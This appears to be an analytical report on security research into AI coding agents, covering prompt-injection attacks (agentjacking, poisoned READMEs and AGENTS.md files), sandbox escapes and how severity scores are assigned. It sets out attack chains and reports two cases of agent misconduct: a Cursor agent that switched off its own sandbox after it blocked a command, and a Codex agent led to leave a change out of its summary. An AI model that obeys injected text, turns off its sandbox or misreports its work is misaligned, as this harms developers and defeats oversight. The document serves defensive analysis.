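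Three accounts of agentjacking give an 85% success rate but differ on which agents it covers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* give it for popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone, so there may be no measured rate for Cursor or Codex. Muncaster and The Next Web don't report the number of attempts or the versions tested.

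The 100 agents could be the strongest part of the study. Tenet describes "controlled testing", but also says it confirmed that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and Muncaster writes of more than 100 real-world targets. If these were real deployments, at least some of the agents were running under settings that their owners had chosen, which is rare in laboratory tests. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of fake errors that Tenet sent. A hundred successes would be alarming if Tenet sent 120 fake errors, but would suggest that most attempts fail if it sent several thousand.

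The tests showed that Tenet could run code on developers' machines. According to Tenet, an attacker could then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, among other things. Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on June 3, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem and added a filter that blocks one string. An attacker could presumably avoid the filter by rewording the message. CPO Magazine reported that Tenet also released a free configuration meant to block the attack, and that it was unclear whether anyone had used agentjacking in a real attack.

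About a week later, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch of Tenet's product and linked it to the agentjacking research. Forever also sells the kind of monitoring that its study recommends. Such commercial interests are normal in computer security and don't make the findings wrong, but they give companies more reason to publicise 2,388 exposed organisations than to explain how few of them might be vulnerable.

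### A clean repository and hidden text in Azure DevOps

Mozilla's 0DIN, an AI security research team, demonstrated an attack with no malicious code in the repository. Cyber Security News' *New Claude Code Attack Allows Attackers to Take Full Control* (2026) dates the proof of concept to June 25, 2026. The developer only has to ask Claude Code to set up a project from GitHub. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*, the README describes an ordinary installation, but a start-up script is built to fail. Claude Code tries to fix the error by running another harmless-looking command, which fetches the attacker's code from outside the repository. The attacker can then run commands on the developer's machine and read any secret the developer can read. The 0DIN researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, describe this remote access as "three indirection steps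 away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated".

This is a borderline case of prompt injection. The agent follows a stranger's instructions, but the developer asked it to set up the project, and people normally do that by following the README. A hurried programmer could easily have run the same commands by hand. Using the agent removes the chance that a person would find the error odd and stop to look.

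Tom's Hardware notes that a company that tightly controls network access could catch the attack. Claude Code's sandbox might also have blocked it if the developer had turned the sandbox on.

Tom's Hardware reports no success rate, model or version for the 0DIN test. It also says that almost every agent is susceptible, which is plausible but more than a demonstration on Claude Code can establish. 0DIN offers advice rather than a patch. It says agents should inspect what a command will actually run, and developers shouldn't trust an unknown project or rely on the agent to judge its safety.

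*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, can manipulate a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because someone who can leave text in one project may have no right to open another, but the developer's agent often does. The danger depends on who can write in the project, how much else the developer can read, and whether the agent can send the data out. If only colleagues can write there, an attacker must either be an insider or compromise one.

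### How the choice of text affects the success rate

The Forever study shows that whether an agent obeys a harmful request can depend on the text around it. According to its researchers, an agent refuses a short request to install the package, but the same product obeys more than 90% of the time when the request is in the file, whose length and mundane tone help it get through.

Tenet turned this into a method in a follow-up study in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the company used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. The attacker learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept, and revised the text until the target ran it. A success rate measured only on the final text would not count the earlier refusals.

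Suppose a researcher writes twenty versions of an attack. The agent always refuses nineteen of them and obeys the remaining one 90% of the time. The researcher can truthfully report a success rate of 90%, even though the average across all twenty versions is 4.5%. An attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it will also discard the versions that fail, so 90% is a fair estimate of what that attacker could achieve. The rate would probably be lower for an attacker who has to guess which agent, model and settings the victim uses.

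Picking the best version can also inflate the figure by luck. If all twenty versions really worked half the time and the researcher tried each one ten times, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would succeed eight times or more. The researcher could correct for this by measuring the chosen version's success rate in new attempts.

The number of attempts also affects how precisely a success rate can be estimated. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, whereas 900 in 1,000 would narrow the range to roughly 88% to 92%. Readers can't judge this precision when a percentage is published without a count.

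Some reports indicate that their figure is a best case. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives a success rate of "up to 85%", which is unrelated to Tenet's 85%. The 79% in *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) comes from a benchmark of 696 variants, so it depends much less on one well-chosen text.

### From one working attack to a general risk

A single successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible. This is valuable because, until somebody tries the attack, a vendor can reasonably hope that a trained refusal or an approval prompt would stop it. But the proof covers only the conditions of the test, which can be hard to meet.

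NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on Codex that starts with a malicious software library already in the project. The library writes an `AGENTS.md` file that gets Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit the change from its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added little risk, since an attacker who controls a library can already run code. That's mostly right, but the false summary is a new problem for a developer who relies on it to review the agent's work.

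An agent's settings can matter as much as the attacker's starting position. Backslash Security used an instruction file to steal credentials through Codex's exec mode, which is meant for unattended pipelines and doesn't ask for approval before each command. In an ordinary session, Codex might have asked the user to approve the same command, and the user could have refused.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested an attack called Friendly Fire on several models, which helps to show how far the result extends. The attack put hostile text in the documentation of an open-source library. When a user asked an agent to check the library's security, the agent ran the attacker's program. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, the same text worked unchanged on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in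 modes that let a model approve commands. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack also avoided Claude Code's folder-trust warning, which attacks through configuration files tend to trigger.

Roey Eliyahu, who heads the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged on two vendors' products and four models reveals "a structural property" of these agents, and that no patch to the model will fix it. Eliyahu sells security software, but David C of the NCSC reached much the same view based on how language models process text. They are probably right that new attacks of this kind will keep appearing, but that doesn't mean any particular developer is likely to be hit by one. Newer models might resist the Friendly Fire text, and older ones that nobody tested might be just as vulnerable. Published demonstrations are also a skewed sample, because researchers have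 less reason to publish attacks that fail.

A demonstration also can't show how often attackers use a technique, and careless labelling can make it look like a real attack. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the 0DIN proof of concept, but its full title ends "to Compromise Developer Machines". Anyone who counted incidents by their titles would wrongly include it as a case in which developers were compromised.

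Evidence that attackers use prompt injection has to come from other sources, such as malware collections. Google Cloud describes a hostile project file, packaged as a coding challenge, that was submitted to the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Google's analysts confirmed it was malicious and linked it to an attacker group they were already tracking. The code editor processes this file when a developer opens the folder, so it isn't a prompt injection, but it shows that real attackers plant files in projects to reach developers.

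Researchers can also test agents in more realistic conditions by leaving something harmless for them to find. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a team that found 120 websites whose documentation for AI agents pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The team registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages did no damage, and the number of agents that read the documentation without installing anything is unknown. But the installations took place on real corporate networks, under settings the researchers did not choose.

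## Demonstrations of sandbox escape and ordinary software flaws

Forever and Tenet mainly tested whether a coding agent would obey a stranger. Other security researchers assume it will, and test whether the sandbox and the programs around it can then contain the agent. That assumption is fair because sandboxes are meant to contain misled agents. But it makes their results poor evidence of how easily an attacker can mislead an agent. Several of the flaws they found also don't involve the model at all.

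### Pillar Security's seven findings

In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven ways for a coding agent to affect the machine outside its sandbox. The affected products were Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox directly. They sort the causes into four failure modes.

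| Failure mode | Product | What the agent could do | What acted outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list with gaps | Antigravity | Use macOS features that the sandbox's rules didn't block | macOS |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Write a hook into a settings file | Cursor's hook engine |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Replace a project's copy of Python | Cursor's Python extension |
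| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Store Git settings in an unprotected place | Cursor's Git integration |
| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | Write a task for the editor | The editor |
| "Safe" command judged by its name | Codex | Run a Git command that looked read-only | Git |
| Privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Send requests to Docker | Docker |

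Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything by default and blocked only particular operations. Google's engineers therefore had to think of every dangerous service and launch route in macOS, and they missed some. Rashidi's test of forbidden-command lists found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Cohen and colleagues recommend blocking everything by default and permitting only what the agent needs. This is safer, but a sandbox that permits too little will break compilers and build tools, and users may turn it off.

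The Codex flaw was in its allow list, the commands it ran without approval because they normally only display information. The list included `git show`, which displays a past change to a project. But options and settings can make Git write files or start other programs, so the command's name isn't enough to tell what it will do. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0.

Docker runs software in isolated containers, and its background service has broad access to the machine. An agent that can reach this service can use it to do things that the agent's own sandbox forbids. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218* appears to describe the Cursor version of this flaw. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a software flaw.) It affected Cursor on macOS when the agent's commands ran automatically in the sandbox and the developer had installed both Docker Desktop and a companion tool. The agent could then start a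 container that could read and change the user's home directory, without a further permission prompt.

### Who wrote the file and who ran it

The other four findings are trust handoffs through files in the project. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, describes perhaps the clearest one. Cursor accepted settings files written for Claude Code, and such a file can contain hooks. The chain has four steps:

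1. An attacker writes an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a README.
2. The agent, working inside the sandbox, writes a small program and a settings file. The settings file names the program as a hook to run when the agent finishes its turn.
3. The agent finishes its turn.
4. Cursor's hook engine reads the settings file and runs the program outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions.

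Cohen tested only the last three steps. The user gave the agent the instruction directly, and the program opened the calculator. A hidden instruction would also have to get past the model's training, although writing two files in a project is a very ordinary request for a coding agent.

Cursor didn't ask the developer to approve the hook's command. Cohen blames a habit of protecting a product's own settings folder but assuming that a folder included for compatibility with another product is harmless. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

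In Lisichkin (2026), *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, the trusted program is a Python extension that comes with Cursor. The extension looks for copies of Python in the project and runs each one to check its version. Cursor's sandbox let the agent replace one of these copies with its own program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox.

The extension recognises a Python environment by its contents, whatever the folder is called, so Cursor couldn't have solved this by protecting the usual folder names. Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or stopping the sandbox from creating the files that make up an environment. The second option would disrupt ordinary work, since coding agents routinely set up Python environments. Turning off the search, or running it inside the sandbox too, seems better.

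The Git finding shows the same problem with lists of protected places. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Cursor protected the obvious location of a project's Git settings but not the other places Git can keep them.

In all four findings the agent writes the file, but in the hostile coding challenge that Google Cloud described, the challenge's creator had to plant it in advance.

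### Whether "escape" is the right word

Pillar Security called its series "The Week of Sandbox Escapes", but some of the coverage disputed that description. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* has a section headed "The escape that isn't one". Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes a trust problem rather than a classic sandbox escape. Pillar itself wrote that the sandbox "was never the boundary".

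Cohen argues that the term "sandbox escape" fits because a sandbox is supposed to control which commands the agent can run on the machine. If the agent gets a forbidden command to run by leaving it in a settings file, the sandbox has failed, whichever program ran the command. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the public record of the hook flaw, also lists sandbox escape among the possible results.

The argument against calling this an escape is that the operating system correctly enforced every rule it had. The fault lies in Cursor's decision to run files that the agent could write, so an engineer who took "escape" to mean a flaw in the sandbox would find nothing there to repair.

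Whether a finding counts as a sandbox escape depends on what the vendor said its sandbox would prevent. "Escape" is a reasonable word for the hook finding, which Cursor treated as a flaw and fixed. It would be the wrong word for OpenAI's code-formatter example, because demonstrating it would only confirm a documented limit.

Antigravity's forbidden list was part of its sandbox, and the list had gaps, so The Next Web goes too far in saying that the researchers never touched the sandbox itself. Cohen and colleagues are more careful, writing "in almost every case".

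### Flaws in the sandbox's own rules

Two Cursor flaws that Cato AI Labs named DuneSlide are sandbox escapes under any definition. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that Cursor 2 ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking for approval. The sandbox was therefore the main enforced barrier between a misled model and the rest of the machine.

The sandbox let each command write to the folder in which it ran, normally the project folder. But the model could specify a different folder, and Cursor would make that folder writable too. A hidden instruction could therefore get the agent to choose a sensitive folder outside the project. macOS enforced the sandbox rules correctly, but Cursor had let the model's choice of folder change those rules.

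The other flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Before the agent wrote to a file, Cursor followed any link to check that its real destination was inside the project. If Cursor couldn't complete the check, for instance because it lacked permission to read part of the path, it used the link's own location instead. The link was inside the project, so Cursor allowed the write, which then changed a file outside the project. A safer design would have refused any write whose destination it couldn't confirm.

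Either flaw let an attacker overwrite the program that applies Cursor's sandbox, so the agent's later commands ran outside the sandbox. The attack required only that a developer make an ordinary request that led the agent to read the attacker's text, such as a web search result. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* gives the working-folder flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Cursor at first rejected both reports, then fixed the flaws in version 3.0, released in April 2026.

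Ravia points out that a remote attacker can't normally choose the folder in which a program on someone's laptop runs, or create links there, so programmers could reasonably treat mistakes in how code handles those folders and links as minor. A coding agent routinely chooses folders and creates links, and prompt injection lets strangers ask it to, so old and apparently harmless code becomes worth attacking.

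Symbolic links can also mislead the person who approves an action. In July 2026 Maor Dokhanian of the security company Wiz described an attack called GhostApproval that worked on six assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. According to IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*, a repository contains a link that looks like a harmless settings file but points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. The README contains instructions for the agent to add lines to the apparent settings file. The approval prompt can then describe a harmless local edit, so even a careful developer might approve it. In some cases the agent wrote to the file before the prompt appeared.

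### Settings that take effect in the next session

In a trust handoff, the trusted program outside the sandbox may be the coding agent's own harness when it next starts. The security company Cymulate reported versions of this in three products in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, April 2026), and called the pattern a "configuration-based sandbox escape". Like Pillar, Cymulate assumed that the attacker already controlled what happened inside the sandbox.

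Claude Code's Linux sandbox made a project's main settings file read-only only if the file existed when the session began, and most projects don't have one. A command in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer started Claude Code in that project. Anthropic fixed the flaw 16 days after Cymulate reported it.

Codex had a similar gap. If a project had no `.codex` settings folder, the agent's file-editing tool could create one without approval. The new settings could turn off the sandbox the next time Codex started. They could also leave the sandbox on and name a notification command, which Codex ran outside it. In that case, a developer who checked would have seen the sandbox still active.

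OpenAI replied that changes to these settings require approval and that prompt injection was out of scope. Kalendarov and colleagues answered that no approval prompt appeared when the folder didn't exist yet, and that they had recorded this on video. Their objection seems right because a sandbox should enforce its limits however the hostile instruction arrived. OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026 lists `.codex` as a protected path, which should fix the flaw if the protection also covers a folder that doesn't exist yet.

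Gemini CLI's sandbox was weaker still because its container could write to the user's personal settings folder, so one successful attack affected every later session in any project. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which a program in the container could read and send out without waiting for a restart.

Another Gemini CLI flaw let a malicious program run before the sandbox started. On Windows, Gemini CLI had to find a container program to start the sandbox, and it looked in the project folder first, where an attacker could plant a malicious program. The attack needed neither a misled model nor a sandbox, so it isn't really a sandbox escape, although Kalendarov and colleagues call it one. Windows programs had made this mistake long before coding agents existed. Google had not fixed any of the Gemini CLI flaws when Cymulate published, 90 days after reporting them.

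### The same bugs in many products

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026), two researchers from Palo Alto Networks, argued at that year's Black Hat Asia conference that such flaws are common across the industry. They claim 70 successful attacks "with the same bugs" in the full title of their presentation, *Bad Vibes*, and say in their slides that they sent vendors more than 81 reports before they stopped counting.

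They divide the reports into three types. The 26 command-injection reports cover 16 products and mostly involve a harness that parses a command incorrectly. It classifies a line as containing only permitted commands, but the shell, which runs the line, interprets part of it as another command. In the 43 file-access reports, the agent could write to a place that its rules were supposed to protect, often because the operating system accepts several names for the same file and the rule covered only one. The remaining 13 reports describe sandbox escapes in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

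These types overlap a lot. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman note that most of the earlier bugs are also sandbox escapes, because the agent's file tools and the commands on its allow list usually run outside the sandbox. A mistake in reading a command therefore matters more in a sandboxed product than one might expect, since the command may then run outside the sandbox.

Their history of one Gemini CLI flaw shows why a patch may not fully fix a problem. On Windows, the program checked only the start of a command line, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. Google's first fix split the line into separate commands and checked each. But PowerShell, the Windows shell involved, is also a full programming language and can start programs in ways that the new check didn't count as commands.

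The products can't be ranked by number of reports, which probably reflects where the researchers spent their time. Claude Code accounts for 14 of the reports and Cursor for 13, while several smaller tools have one each. Public records are no better as a guide, since all these reports led to only 18 CVEs. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that a product with few CVEs probably has undiscovered or unlisted flaws. Like Kalendarov and colleagues, they advise running coding agents in a separate container or virtual machine. This reduces the number of trusted programs that can read the agent's files, unless the developer later opens the same project in an ordinary editor.

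### Attacks that need no injected instruction

A hostile project can sometimes attack the harness directly. In August 2026 Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line agent ran a setup command from a downloaded repository before asking whether the developer trusted it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, this happened when the developer started the agent in a mode that makes a fresh copy of the project. The command ran outside the sandbox even when sandboxing was switched on. No model was involved in running the command, so a model more resistant to malicious instructions would have offered no more protection. Within three days Cursor changed the agent to ask for trust before running the command, but Manifold said the command still ran outside the sandbox.

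Manifold followed this in September with GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven agents. Grith, which analysed the findings, traces all eight to a Git setting that names a program for Git to run. Coding agents often run Git in the background to learn about a project, and doing so was enough to start the attacker's program. Four of the flaws had no patch when Manifold published its findings.

The attack works only if the victim receives the project as a folder, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, because an ordinary download through Git doesn't copy these settings. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* notes that colleagues and consultants do share projects this way. Still, the risk is much smaller than it would be if opening any repository were enough.

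#### Plugin4Shell

The security company AIR found that a reviewed plugin could change without the developer's knowledge. Plugin marketplaces can "pin" a plugin by recording a fingerprint of the exact version reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code under the same fingerprint. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and built working attacks on all four products.

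AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the developer doesn't have to do anything. But the developer must already have the plugin, the attacker must own or take over its repository, and the marketplace must move its pin to a new version. For three of the products, the attack also relies on misleading names that the repository's host must allow. GitHub forbids these names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers don't. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub pointed to this protection in its reply, and that the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

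AIR says it has proven the whole chain "end to end", and it has good evidence for the parts. In earlier research, a plugin AIR built reached more than 26,000 agents, and AIR identified 925 skills that somebody had taken over from their original maintainers. But the plugin's spread, the hijacked skills and a laboratory attack on pinning are separate results, and together they don't show that anyone has used Plugin4Shell to attack real users. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who use both were safe.

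Plugin4Shell should be classified as an untrusted component that gets in through a software flaw. A trained refusal or a better classifier wouldn't help, because the substitution never appears in the model's input. To fix the flaw, the agent only has to compare the version it received with the one it requested. Anthropic and OpenAI have patched their products. Microsoft had not patched Copilot when AIR published. Google has retired Gemini CLI and is directing users to Antigravity, which doesn't use this pinning system.

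#### The OpenCode flaw

OpenCode is a popular open-source coding agent made by Anomaly. In October 2026, Eilon Cohen of Pillar disclosed that a malicious MCP server could run commands on a developer's machine while the developer was connecting OpenCode to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) explains that the server sends a web address for signing in. On Windows, OpenCode passed this address to PowerShell without properly marking it as data, so PowerShell could run part of it as a command.

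This is command injection. Its name is confusingly similar to prompt injection, but like SQL injection, it has a reliable fix. A programmer can pass the address to the browser as a separate value that no shell interprets.

The attack affects only Windows, including the Linux environment that runs inside it, and requires the developer to connect to a hostile server. Anomaly said malicious servers were outside its threat model, but fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 without publishing an advisory. Pillar rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, which seems high for an attack that depends on the developer connecting to a hostile server. Developers who try unfamiliar servers should update, though the risk is small for those who use only servers they run themselves.

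### The browsers built into coding tools

Forever's research on built-in browsers, published in October 2026, covers several of these kinds of failure. Coding tools increasingly include a browser so the agent can preview a project or read a web page. Forever tested five products against three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what appears in the address bar. Help Net Security reports that one of the rules failed in every product.

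| Product | What failed | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page got the agent to run a command | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Fixed |
| Codex | A local file could read the rest of the disk | No fix |
| VS Code | A local file could read the rest of the disk | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Not among the flaws listed as still open |

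The attacks on Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop used a project disguised as a financial report. When the developer asked the assistant to set it up, it offered a link to a page in the project. One click let the page collect login keys and other secrets from Forever's test machine and send them out. The assistant's link made the click more likely, but the browser's weak separation of files made the theft possible, so this is mostly an ordinary software flaw. The same is true of the Copilot attack, a form of phishing in which Forever displayed GitHub's address above a fake sign-in form, making it unusually convincing.

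The Cursor attack is harder to classify. The page showed the developer a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command. Although the page contained no instruction to do so, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, and the command opened the calculator.

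| Step | Who or what acted | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took up the hidden command | The page's author and the model | Indirect prompt injection |
| The developer approved it | The developer, misled by the page | Approval given on false information |
| The sandbox blocked it | Cursor's sandbox | A restriction that worked |
| The agent turned the sandbox off and retried | The model, using a control that Cursor gave it | A design flaw, and overreach if the agent knew it was exceeding its permission |
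| The command ran with the developer's full permissions | The developer's machine | Sandbox escape by its effect |

Calling the whole chain a prompt injection would leave out the fourth step, which the attacker neither requested nor needed to foresee, while calling it a rogue agent would leave out the first, since the agent was carrying out the attacker's command throughout. The developer had approved the command, but Help Net Security describes only one keypress, so apparently nobody separately approved running it without the sandbox.

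Whether the agent overreached depends on how it interpreted the block. It may have recognised the sandbox as a limit it had no permission to remove, or it may have treated the block as an ordinary error to fix, like a missing package or a wrong path. Help Net Security doesn't reproduce the agent's reasoning or give a success rate, but it notes that the attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Weizman reported similar behaviour from the Downloads research, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

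Cursor's part in the failure is clearer. Its sandbox stopped the attack, but its harness then let the agent turn the sandbox off. If the harness had allowed only the developer to do that, the command would have stayed blocked regardless of the agent's reasoning.

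## How vendors and scoring systems judge a report

A CVE number, like the one for Cursor's hook flaw, only identifies a flaw. A severity score, like the 9.8 for one of the DuneSlide flaws, estimates how bad an attack could be. A bounty, like the one OpenAI paid for the `git show` flaw in Codex, reflects the vendor's own rules. None of these proves that a flaw is serious.

### What a CVE number certifies

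MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors it. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a published CVE record needs only a number, a description and at least one public reference. The organisation that assigns the number can be a research group, a bug-bounty company or the vendor itself.

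A CVE number therefore means that one of these organisations accepted that a flaw exists and gave it a shared name. The organisation can do this without an independent expert reproducing the flaw, and without evidence that the flaw is serious or that anyone has exploited it.

The lack of an identifying number also proves little. When Cohen and colleagues published their overview in July 2026, OpenAI had patched the `git show` flaw and Cursor had patched the flaw involving Git settings, but neither flaw had received a number yet.

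### How a CVSS score is built

Most published severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry association FIRST maintains. The scorer chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns these into a base score from 0 to 10.

CVE-2025-53773 is the flaw that let GitHub Copilot edit the settings file controlling its own approval prompts. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, gives Microsoft's score of 7.8 under CVSS version 3.1. A string called a vector records each metric's value in abbreviated form. For example, `AV:L` means the attack vector is local.

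| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local | The attack takes effect through something on the victim's machine | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attacker can expect it to work repeatedly | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account on the machine | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | The victim has to do something | 0.62 |
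| Scope (S) | Unchanged | The damage stays under the same security authority | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | The attacker can read the victim's data | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | The attacker can change it | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | High | The attacker can make it unusable | 0.56 |

The first four metrics describe how easy the attack is. Multiplying their weights together and then by 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 1.83. The three impact metrics each have a weight of 0.56, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or 5.87. The sum is 7.71, which the formula rounds up to 7.8. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists the same two components, rounded to 1.8 and 5.9.

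Impact makes up about three-quarters of this score. A flaw that lets an attacker run any command as the developer normally rates "high" on all three impact metrics, and with those ratings even the most difficult attack the scale can describe scores 6.0. This is one reason flaws in coding agents so often have alarming scores. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw that scored only 5.0, mainly because Microsoft judged that it affected integrity alone.

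Microsoft's title for the first flaw includes "remote code execution", although the vector lists the attack as "local". Both can be right because the attacker may be far away, but the attack happens when a program on the developer's machine processes the attacker's text.

An optional second part of the vector adjusts the score for current circumstances. Microsoft recorded that a fix existed and that exploit code was "unproven", which lowered the score to 6.8, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The "unproven" rating is doubtful because the record linked to a public write-up of the attack within hours of publication. "Proof of concept" might have been a better choice, and would have made the score 7.0.

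### Where coding agents fit the scale badly

CVSS version 3.1 has only two values for user interaction, "none" and "required". Microsoft chose "required", presumably because a developer has to ask Copilot for something before it reads the hostile text. That is ordinary use of the product, but it gets the same value as clicking through several warnings. If Microsoft had chosen "none", the score would have been 8.4.

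Scorers don't consistently decide whether an attack requires user interaction. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires it can't score above 9.6, so a 9.8 means the scorer decided that the victim didn't have to do anything. Yet the DuneSlide attack starts with a developer making an ordinary request, much like the Copilot attack. Pillar's proposed 9.8 for OpenCode is harder to defend, because the developer has to connect to a hostile server. Changing user interaction to "required" in the usual vector for a 9.8 lowers the score to 8.8.

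Attack complexity also has two values. It is low if an attacker can expect repeated success, and high if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. Prompt injection doesn't fit either description well. Forever's settings change worked on Claude Code about half the time, which is unreliable against one developer but good enough for an attacker who can reach a thousand. For the Copilot flaw, choosing "high" would have lowered the score from 7.8 to 7.0, with no option in between. A new model could also make an attack much less successful without any change to the flawed code.

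CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, is somewhat better. It distinguishes passive from active user interaction and lets scorers record that an attack may need several attempts, but they still can't record a success rate.

Base scores also leave out how many people are exposed. FIRST tells scorers to assume the victim has whatever configuration the attack needs. For Cursor's Docker flaw, they would assume a Mac with Docker Desktop and a companion tool, even if few Cursor users have that combination.

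Other ratings estimate how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. STAR Labs lists an EPSS score of about 2.6% for the 7.8-rated Copilot flaw, and Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely". A day after publication, CISA recorded no known exploitation, but judged that a successful attack would give the attacker total control of the affected software. A low likelihood of exploitation is compatible with a high CVSS score, since a dangerous flaw may still be unlikely to attract attackers.

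### CWE-1427 and the limits of weakness labels

A CVE record usually also lists a weakness type from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that text from the developer's instructions.

CWE-1427 is a reasonable label for prompt injection but a poor guide to fixing it. Its name includes "neutralization", a word CWE also uses for SQL injection, which suggests that prompt injection has a similarly dependable fix. According to David C of the NCSC, language models have no such fix.

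Microsoft classified the Copilot flaw as CWE-77 (command injection) rather than CWE-1427 (prompt injection). That is slightly odd, because the central mistake was letting an agent change its own approval settings. Microsoft described the second Copilot flaw as "improper validation of generative AI output", which matches the name of a third entry, CWE-1426. Avoiding the prompt injection label makes some sense, since Microsoft could protect a settings file but couldn't guarantee that nobody would fool the model. But anyone who counts prompt injection attacks by searching for CWE-1427 will miss cases like these.

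### Known exploited vulnerabilities

CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as an update. Attempted exploitation is enough, including an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code are not enough. Unlike a CVE number or a CVSS score, a KEV listing is therefore evidence that somebody has tried to exploit the flaw in the wild.

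US federal agencies have to act on these listings. A June 2026 CISA directive requires them to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check for signs of intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can defer low-risk fixes.

The AI-related listings that have attracted attention are for software around coding agents, and none is for a coding agent itself:

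- Langflow, a tool for building agents, entered the catalogue after attackers used a flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, as SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list* reports. CISA added a second Langflow flaw in March 2026.
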